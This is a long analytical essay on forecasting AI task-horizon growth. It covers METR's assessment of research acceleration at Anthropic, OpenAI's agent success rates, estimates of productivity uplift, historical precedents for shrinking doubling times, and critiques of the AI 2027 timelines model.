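OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On this model, AI would reach a one-month 50% horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month 80% horizon seven years later than by simple extrapolation. If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer.

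When Whitfill and colleagues added human labour to the model, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because they assumed that staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, although the calculation gives labour twice the weight of compute. On the same figures, labour growing 1.6-fold a year would raise algorithmic efficiency by about 35% a year, while labour growing tenfold a year would more than quadruple it. If AI could expand the effective workforce that quickly, compute growth would no longer determine how fast horizons grow. The forecast therefore depends on how far labour can replace compute, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of this disagree.

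### How short a generation can get

In Tadepalli's equations, each improvement starts producing the next one immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before it can help build its successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't shrink towards zero, AI can go through only finitely many generations by any given date. Capability then can't become infinite at a finite date, whereas in Tadepalli's model it does when both returns exceed 1.

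Growth can still be superexponential for a while if generation time has a floor. Suppose each generation doubles the horizon, starting from 16 hours. The first generation takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a floor of two months. The horizon passes a work-year after about 21 months, as it would without the floor. From then on it doubles every two months, which is exponential growth. By month 40, when the horizon would become infinite without the floor, it is about 780 work-years.

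Ord considers a path like this plausible, with capability eventually levelling off for other reasons. The path depends on each generation improving by the same proportion. If that proportion kept rising, growth could remain superexponential even with a fixed generation time, though capability still wouldn't become infinite in finite time.

Nobody knows how short generation times can get. New chipmaking equipment can take decades to develop and a better training method can take months, but an agent can take only seconds to rewrite the software it runs in. The fastest improvement loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training.

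For forecasts of when agents will reach a horizon of one work-year, the floor matters only if it is close to the current generation time. In the example, a floor of three and a half months would delay that horizon from month 21 to month 25, compared with month 28 under steady doubling.

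## Evidence from inside AI companies

Only AI companies know how strong their unreleased models are and how much of their research AI agents do, so the best evidence on research feedback comes from inside them. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that agents can reliably complete only research tasks that take people a few minutes.

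### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes their access as unprecedented. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

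METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely. Returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so Anthropic would have needed a remarkable increase in its other inputs to achieve one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). From this and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

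The next table shows what each estimate would mean for a horizon that had been doubling every four months, if each doubling still took the same number of points.

| Estimate | Speed-up | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest models | 1.7 | 2.4 months |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 2.1 months (1.4 to 2.7) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.4 to 3.6 months |
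| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 2.9 months |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | about 2 months (1.3 to 3.1) |

Anthropic published the 1.7 figure with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Their scores made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a one-time jump.

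The 95% interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). When METR tried different assumptions about how benchmark task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The result therefore depends on how the index spaces its scores. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so fewer hard questions remain to distinguish the newest models.

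### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

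METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. If the pace had already doubled by then, those causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew. If it had not, the pace must have kept rising during the year. An average growth rate since October 2025 cannot show which happened. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, but the published evidence is equally consistent with a regime shift.

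Whether the acceleration continues also depends on bottlenecks. METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

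Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two other facts that bear on METR's independence. METR took no payment, but one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion.

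In an earlier case, redactions made the acceleration look smaller, although they might be expected to make it look larger. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but described a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

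### Catching up and rising inputs

Naam thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with the leading companies. METR likewise lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 as one reason its estimate could be too high.

A company that catches up to the frontier can double its rate of improvement without the frontier speeding up much. In a hypothetical example, the best models in the world gain 14 points a year. One company gains 10 points a year while it is behind and 19 after it catches up. Its pace has risen 1.9-fold, but it is improving only 1.4 times as fast as the frontier did.

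Evidence from other companies fits this explanation fairly well. The record score on the public Epoch index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster, and some of the difference may come from how the two versions calculate scores.

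METR's own estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the lower figure could understate how much Anthropic has accelerated.

Catching up to competitors can't explain fast growth for long, because a company that has taken the lead has nobody left to copy. If Anthropic's next few models keep improving at twice the old rate while no competitor is ahead of them, catching up will become a much weaker explanation.

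Another explanation for the acceleration is that AI companies have put more resources into research. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

This contradicts METR less directly than it may seem to, because METR ruled out faster growth in *training compute*, but a company can also hire more people or run more experiments. The cost of running AI agents complicates the comparison, because an economist could count it as an input, while METR would count what the agents achieve as AI's contribution. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. An acceleration from spending would end once spending growth stopped accelerating, whereas one from better AI could continue as the AI improves.

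### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI has published monthly estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. The series it published in September covered January to July, and a longer one published in November used an updated method. The success rates in the next table come from OpenAI. The horizons are rough estimates made by fitting METR's logistic curve to the two success rates for each month, treating tasks in one group as three hours long and tasks in the other as six hours long.

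| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months. The curve of success against task length became flatter because success improved much more on the longer tasks. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

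Naam uses OpenAI's data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This is higher than the figure the data give directly, because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from data that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't be used to measure growth.

Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. Judging from his ratio of 33 to 1, the benchmark-based estimate for OpenAI is almost nine hours. Much of that gap may arise because METR uses newcomers' times, and an expert on the project can be about ten times faster. If OpenAI's times are closer to an expert's, only about a threefold gap is left to explain.

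Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which matters more because a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario predicts. If horizons on real research tasks were growing superexponentially at the 80% level, OpenAI's data should have shown some sign of it.

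Changes in the mix of tasks make any trend in these data uncertain. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. If monitoring rose from 20% to 40% of requests and agents succeeded at 25% of everything else, their overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% even though they had not improved at any task.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the increase. These changes could also hide progress. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder three-hour tasks than before, and success rates would then rise less than the agents' ability.

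### Faster research with unreliable agents

METR's finding and Naam's could both be right, because an agent can save researchers time long before it becomes reliable. Suppose a researcher has a four-hour task and spends half an hour explaining it to an agent and checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand.

- With a 23% success rate, the task takes the researcher 3.6 hours on average, which is 1.1 times as fast as working alone.
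- With a 46% success rate, it takes 2.7 hours, which is 1.5 times as fast.

The agent has an 80% horizon far below four hours in both cases. The agent's reliability matters even less if the researcher can run several agents at once, as OpenAI's researchers increasingly do. In October, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at the same time during their busiest periods.

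Employees at Anthropic told METR that AI mainly helps people do research and makes few contributions entirely by itself. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that this could change soon.

AECI consists mostly of tasks that a computer can check, which METR lists as another reason it may overestimate the acceleration. OpenAI's agents also do worst at some of the work that would speed up research most. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, but 43% for building research infrastructure.

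People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with every idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers from that stage said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

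In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction and may often fail, so the announcement is compatible with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. OpenAI added that its overall pace of progress would probably not increase as much as its use of agents, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

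The two findings also come from different companies. OpenAI publishes detailed success rates, while Anthropic has published much less about how its agents perform on real work. The same kind of data from Anthropic would show whether reliability on research tasks improved faster at the company whose models appear to have sped up most.

### Uplift from code and surveys

If AI is making research at Anthropic much faster, its researchers should be getting much more done. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

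Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated how much more research the extra code could produce. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI didn't help with anything else. In the simplest version of his model, uplift is the increase in code raised to the power of that share:

uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.8

This version assumes that code can replace other kinds of research work to a moderate degree. Kwa found that the gain hardly changes if researchers instead need code and other work in nearly fixed proportions, provided that they divide their time sensibly.

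| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (with difficulty) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (moderately) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 (easily) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, people spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, people spend almost all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up would produce the same amount of code.

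The estimate is less robust to differences in the code itself. If AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, Kwa gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 would cut the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to about two.

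Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. In late 2025, AI probably already wrote most of the code at Anthropic, and output per person was 2.5 times its old level. It still more than tripled in the next two quarters. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

A harder problem is that researchers may use AI to write code that adds little to research. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to make things they would never have built by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project. One reader of Kwa's note said their team could now test product ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, the amount of code could keep growing without speeding up progress much.

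A 2.5-fold uplift in researchers' productivity would be roughly consistent with METR's finding. Under a formula from Greenblatt that also accounts for compute, it would make overall research about 1.7 times as fast. Reaching the 1.8 implied by METR's 80% guess would take an uplift of about 2.9, and an increase to that level between spring and October is plausible. However, Whitfill and colleagues' figures, which give labour less influence on overall progress, would require an uplift of about 4.5.

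Surveys usually give higher numbers. In an Anthropic survey in March 2026, the median answer was that AI had quadrupled people's output. By October, employees answering informal polls on Slack said Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times as productive on average, about twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the October figure were accurate, Greenblatt's formula would imply that research was moving almost four times as fast, well above METR's estimate. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

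People misjudge how much time AI saves them. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that result, and today's agents are far more capable. METR could not simply repeat the trial, because too many developers now prefer to work with AI.

METR (2026) asked people in a survey how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. When METR looked at what respondents had published, the highest estimates seemed exaggerated. In a review of an Anthropic risk report from February, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, its coarse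 questions and the way it framed them.

Asking people what they would give up to keep AI may measure its effect on productivity better than asking how much faster it makes them. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would trade to keep its best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team can lose 40% of its people and do equally well with agents, the agents make the remaining members about 1.7 times as productive. If agents had made the research staff 12 times as productive, the staff should have been willing to give up more than 90% of their colleagues.

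## Other technologies whose doubling times shrank, and what happened next

Nobody knows how long the recent acceleration in AI will last. None of the six other trends below has kept accelerating up to the present. Two held a faster rate for more than a decade, and the other four slowed down again.

### Choosing the cases

A case qualifies if a published series covers at least a decade or several doublings, and if the doubling time (or halving time, for costs) fell by more than half. It qualifies whether the acceleration lasted or faded.

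This section includes only trends that sped up, so it can't be used to estimate how often trends speed up. Most probably never do. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites eleven studies as evidence that individual technologies improve at roughly constant yearly rates over the long term. Other trends only slow down. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) gives the example of DRAM, the main memory in computers. Chip capacity doubled every 18 months for about 20 years, then every two years from 1998, and only once between 2006 and 2010.

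Picking famous cases adds two opposite biases. People remember large accelerations and forget those that ended after a year, which makes accelerations look more durable than they are. But a trend also attracts the most attention when it is fastest, and a rate chosen because it is unusually high will tend to fall afterwards, even if nothing about the technology has changed.

People can also keep citing a fast doubling time after growth has slowed. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Kryder's law as a roughly yearly doubling of hard-disk density over the past few decades, but density grew that fast for only a few years around 2000.

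### New methods for sequencing DNA and storing data

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing DNA at the centres it funds. At first these centres used Sanger sequencing, a method from 1977. *Historical Perspective, Development and Applications of Next-Generation Sequencing in Plant Virology* gives rounded versions of the institute's figures. The cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to $10 million in 2007, halving roughly every 22 months.

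From January 2008 the figures cover a new generation of machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. By 2013 a genome cost about $8,000, and the halving time had dropped to about seven months. A genome cost $525 in 2022, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*, so the halving time after 2013 rose to about 27 months, slightly longer than before the new machines.

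The size of the acceleration depends on the measure. Between 2007 and 2013, the cost per million bases (the letters of DNA) fell at least 7,000-fold, but the cost per genome fell only 1,250-fold. The new machines read DNA in shorter pieces, so NHGRI assumes that most of them must cover a genome 30 times, compared with six for the old ones. Neither measure includes the cost of analysing the data afterwards.

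Forecasts made during the fast phase were too optimistic. *Sequencing the Connectome* reported that sequencing costs fell 1,000-fold between January 2008 and July 2011. It mistook this three-and-a-half-year period for two and a half years, so it calculated a 15-fold improvement per year instead of about sevenfold. The article added that another hundredfold drop over the next few years would not be surprising. From 2013 to 2022, the cost per genome fell only 15-fold.

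*The effect of next-generation sequencing technology on complex trait research* describes two bursts of rapid development in sequencing, from 1970 to 1977 and from 2005 to 2010, with 28 years of gradual progress in between. A new method drove each burst, and the first did not obviously make the second come sooner.

Hard disk improvement slowed even more after its fast phase. The usual measure is areal density, the number of bits that fit on a square inch of disk. According to the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit sq in*, density grew by 50% a year from the first drive in 1956 until 1971, then by around 25% a year for the next 20 years as the technology matured. Drive makers then introduced magnetoresistive heads, which read data through changes in electrical resistance.

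By 2003, density was doubling every year. Grochowski (2003), in an IBM paper, put the increase since 1956 at 35-million-fold and noted that the trend had changed significantly whenever the industry adopted new technologies. Combined with the museum's rates, that figure implies that density grew about 1,000-fold between 1991 and 2003, to about 70 billion bits per square inch.

Density had reached 744 billion by 2011, according to eWeek's *Video, Audio Storage Requirements to Boost Hard Drive Density*, so it had doubled only every 28 months since 2003. The article also reported a forecast of 1,800 billion by 2016. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn later found in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* that growth over eight years had fallen to 14% a year and was still slowing. Tom's Hardware's *As HDDs gain capacity their areal density barely growth* then reported that density had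 stayed at around 1,100 billion for several years. If it was still there in 2021, it had grown by only about half in a decade. At that rate it would take about 18 years to double, almost six times as long as before the new heads.

### Computing since the Second World War

The cost of computing is the best example of a faster rate that lasted. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimated what a standard amount of computation cost on more than 200 devices, from early calculators to the computers of 2006. A statistical test put the main break in the trend at 1944, when engineers were starting to build computers from relays and vacuum tubes instead of mechanical parts.

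| Period | Time for the cost of computing to halve |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | more than a century |
| 1945 to 1955 | 18 months |
| 1955 to 1965 | 20 months |
| 1965 to 1975 | 23 months |
| 1975 to 1985 | 39 months |
| 1985 to 1995 | 11 months |
| 1995 to 2006 | 14 months |

The estimates before 1945 have large errors, but the change is far too big for those errors to explain. Even in the slowest decade after the war, costs fell more than 30 times as fast as before the war. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and microprocessors followed. *The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends as a series of overlapping S-curves, in which each technology's progress eventually slows and a newer technology takes over.

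Nordhaus also found a clear second acceleration that began around 1985 and lasted about 20 years. It may have come from the spread of microprocessors. Until about 2004, chipmakers could fit more transistors into the same area without using more power. Once they no longer could, heat limited how fast each processor could run.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued the record with data on processors alone. From 2000 to 2005, the cost of computing on them halved about every 18 months. It then halved every 40 months until 2015, about the same pace as in 1975 to 1985. (Their abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but their figures for processors show one after 2005 as well.)

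The average halving time for costs from 2015 to 2022 was about 21 years. That number depends heavily on one of the four benchmarks, on which costs rose. Without it, the halving time would be almost eight years. The cost of graphics processors (GPUs), which developers use to train AI, fell faster, halving every 25 months before 2015 and every 44 months afterwards.

People near the peak could easily have expected the acceleration to continue. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for information technology, noted that progress seemed to be speeding up. In 2011 there was statistical support for this view. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six series on data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected steady exponential growth in all six. One of the curves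 they fitted was

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are fitted to each series. When λ is zero, the curve becomes an exponential. When it is negative, the doubling time falls in a straight line until it reaches zero, at which point performance is infinite. The curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last is a curve of this kind, with a λ of about −0.15.

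The fitted λ was negative in all six series. However, two exponentials joined at a corner scored slightly better on five of them, and Nagy and colleagues considered the differences too small to choose between the curves. The dates at which performance would become infinite were too uncertain to be useful. Researchers comparing curves on METR's horizons have the same difficulty choosing between them, and they have only seven years of data, while Nagy and colleagues had more than a century.

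Someone relying on the hyperbolic curve in 2011 would have expected disks and processors to improve at an increasing rate, but both improved more slowly over the following decade. Nagy and colleagues warned that their curves described the past and might not predict the future, and that hyperbolic growth would have to break down before performance became infinite.

Each of their series spans several technologies, such as mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and integrated circuits, so their result can be consistent with the studies that find constant rates for individual technologies. Even if every technology improves at its own steady rate, the combined trend speeds up whenever a faster-improving one takes over. Task horizons also span several training methods, so a past acceleration doesn't show that progress with any one method is accelerating.

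### Money for training AI

The compute used to train AI systems began to grow faster around 2010, about when deep learning became the leading approach. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 notable systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before the change and every four to nine months after it.

Cheaper chips account for only a small part of this growth. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, but Coyle and Hampton's figures imply that the computation a dollar of GPU spending could buy grew only about 1.4-fold a year before 2015 and 1.2-fold a year afterwards. So most of the growth must have come from developers spending more, by buying more chips or running them for longer.

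The first widely cited estimate overstated how fast training compute was growing. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used about ten times as much data and found a doubling time closer to six months. In a four-year forecast, compute would grow about 18,000-fold at the faster rate and 256-fold at the slower one. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 also relies on a small number of leading models, so it could change in a similar way.

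The slower rate has held. Cunningham and colleagues put growth at four- to fivefold a year, which is a doubling every five to six months. But spending can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever, and OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028.

### Population and ideas

World population is the clearest case of growth that fed on itself. More people came up with more ideas, and the resulting technology could support even more people. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a hyperbolic equation for this growth in *Science*. According to *1960*, an essay on the history of this idea, the equation matched population almost perfectly from the Stone Age to von Foerster's own time. Population hardly grew between 2000 and 1000 BC, but it doubled between 1910 and 1960.

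The title of von Foerster's paper gave the date when population would become infinite, Friday 13 November 2026. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer published a model of the same loop between population and technology, in a paper that went back to one million BC.

The acceleration ended soon after von Foerster described it. Population doubled again in 39 years, from 3 billion in 1960 to 6 billion in 1999, but its growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s. Between 1999 and 2022 population grew to 8 billion, a pace at which doubling takes about 55 years. World output also grew fastest in the decades after the Second World War.

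Growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer, which broke the link between better technology and faster population growth. AI research doesn't depend on birth rates, since a company with more revenue can buy more chips and run more AI researchers. But it has its own bottlenecks, such as the supply of chips and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and a good fit to past data would not show when one of them was about to slow progress.

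### The six sequels compared

The table gives doubling times, or halving times for costs. Computing appears twice because its cost began to fall faster on two separate occasions.

| Trend | Before | Fast phase | Afterwards | Main cause | Sequel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sequencing a genome | 22 months (2001–2007) | 7 months (2007–2013) | 27 months (2013–2022) | New method | Returned to about the old rate |
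| Hard-disk density | 37 months (1971–1991) | 12 months (around 2003) | 28 months (2003–2011), then about 18 years | New method | Slowed below the old rate |
| Cost of computing, from 1945 | More than a century | 18 months (1945–1955) | 20 to 39 months (1955–1985) | Series of new methods | Mostly held the faster rate |
| Cost of computing, from 1985 | 39 months (1975–1985) | 11 to 14 months (1985–2006) | 40 months (2005–2015), then longer | Probably microprocessors | Returned to the old rate, then slowed below it |
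| Compute for training AI | 17 to 29 months (before about 2010) | 4 to 9 months (about 2010–2022) | 5 to 6 months | More money | Has held the faster rate so far |
| World population | More than 1,000 years (2000–1000 BC) | 50 years (1910–1960) | 39 years (1960–1999), then 55 years | Feedback | Accelerated briefly, then returned to about the 1910–1960 rate |

Reasoning models most resemble the new sequencing machines and disk heads, because each was a new method that raised the growth rate within a few years. If the parallel holds, horizons will keep growing at the faster rate only while developers can extend the new method or replace it in time, as engineers did with computers after 1945 but failed to do with disks. The growth of reinforcement learning also resembles the growth of training compute, because developers can increase both quickly by spending more, but only until they reach their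 budget limits.

Population is the closest parallel to research feedback. Computing is another, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. But the cost of computing halved only every 40 months from 2005 to 2015, compared with every 18 months just after the Second World War. So a technology can help to improve itself for a long time without its doubling times continuing to shrink. This is weaker evidence about AI that could do most of the research, because computers did only part of the engineers' work.

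None of these cases resembles inherent superexponentiality. Bits per square inch and dollars per genome measure a product directly rather than in human working time, so the histories of disks and sequencing machines aren't evidence about whether each further increase in task length takes less extra skill.

A fast phase can matter even if it ends. Sequencing and disk density each went through about ten doublings during their fast phases, and the cost of computing halved almost 20 times in the two decades after 1985. Horizons have doubled about seven times since GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about five minutes. If their fast phase ended ten doublings after GPT-4o, horizons would reach about 85 hours, or two working weeks. If it ended after 20 doublings, they would reach more than 40 work-years. A doubling of disk density doesn't correspond to any particular increase in task length, so these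 numbers only illustrate how widely the precedents differ.

Six cases also give a very weak base rate. Even if 39% of all accelerating trends kept accelerating, a random sample of six independent cases would still have a 5% chance of including none that did. These six are not independent, because two come from the same history of computing costs and the compute used to train AI depends on some of the same chips. If they are worth only four independent cases, the share of trends that could keep accelerating and still leave a 5% chance of finding none rises from 39% to 53%.

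The result also depends on the date of the forecast. Population counts here as a trend that stopped accelerating because von Foerster's paper appeared in 1960, just before growth peaked. Someone who noticed the same pattern in 1800 and predicted further acceleration would have been right for more than 150 years.

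## Forecasts that assumed shrinking doubling times, and how they have done

Forecasters have assumed shrinking doubling times for AI task horizons since April 2025, when Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027. The colleagues who built the scenario's timelines model have since replaced it and changed their forecast dates several times, but they still assume that each doubling is easier than the last.

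### The curves behind AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two models started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months, then calculated when the horizon would reach the length required for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central estimate of that length was 1.5 work-months, or about 250 hours. Lifland's was ten work-years on METR's scale, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

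Both forecasters split their probability among three curves. The table shows the weights and how long each curve takes to reach the two requirements, without research feedback.

| Time taken by each doubling | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight | Months to 250 hours | Months to ten work-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 45% | 50% | 45 | 73 |
| 10% less than the last | 45% | 40% | 29 | 37 |
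| 10% more than the last | 10% | 10% | 71 | 168 |

If doubling times shrink, the horizon a superhuman coder needs has much less effect on when one arrives. Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months if doubling times stay constant but only eight if they shrink. With shrinking doubling times, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, about when it would reach 250 hours with constant ones.

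The model then added research feedback to all three curves, so doubling times shrank even in its "exponential" case. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 when the model included uncertainty about most of the inputs. He put more weight on his other model, in which the shape of the horizon curve mattered less and the median was December 2028. His overall median was 2030.

The scenario was therefore faster than Lifland expected. He explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028.

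### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing in part that very little supported the 10% figure. Lifland and Jurkovic had cited METR's faster trend since 2024, which they acknowledged rested on few data points. They had also argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They weren't sure this would hold for AI systems, which had relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

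Another argument was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, this would make progress between releases look faster than it really was, and Lifland and Jurkovic later withdrew the argument. The only argument for 10% in particular was a guess, given with a graph elsewhere in *AI 2027*, that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. titotal agreed that this fits the 10% figure, since each step is roughly six doublings and 0.9^6 is about a half, but objected that no measurement supported the guess. The original model nevertheless treated the figure as exact.

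When titotal fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the best fit had a first doubling time of 4.6 months, with each later doubling taking 8.4% less time than the one before. That is close to what Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed. But another upward-bending curve fitted almost as well, and it puts the horizon at only a few months by 2030, when the first curve has already reached infinity.

The 10% figure also had a surprisingly large effect on the result. The shrinking curve becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the starting horizon, because that date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the shrinking curve would reach 250 hours only 15 months later than it otherwise would, while the constant one would be delayed by more than 13 years.

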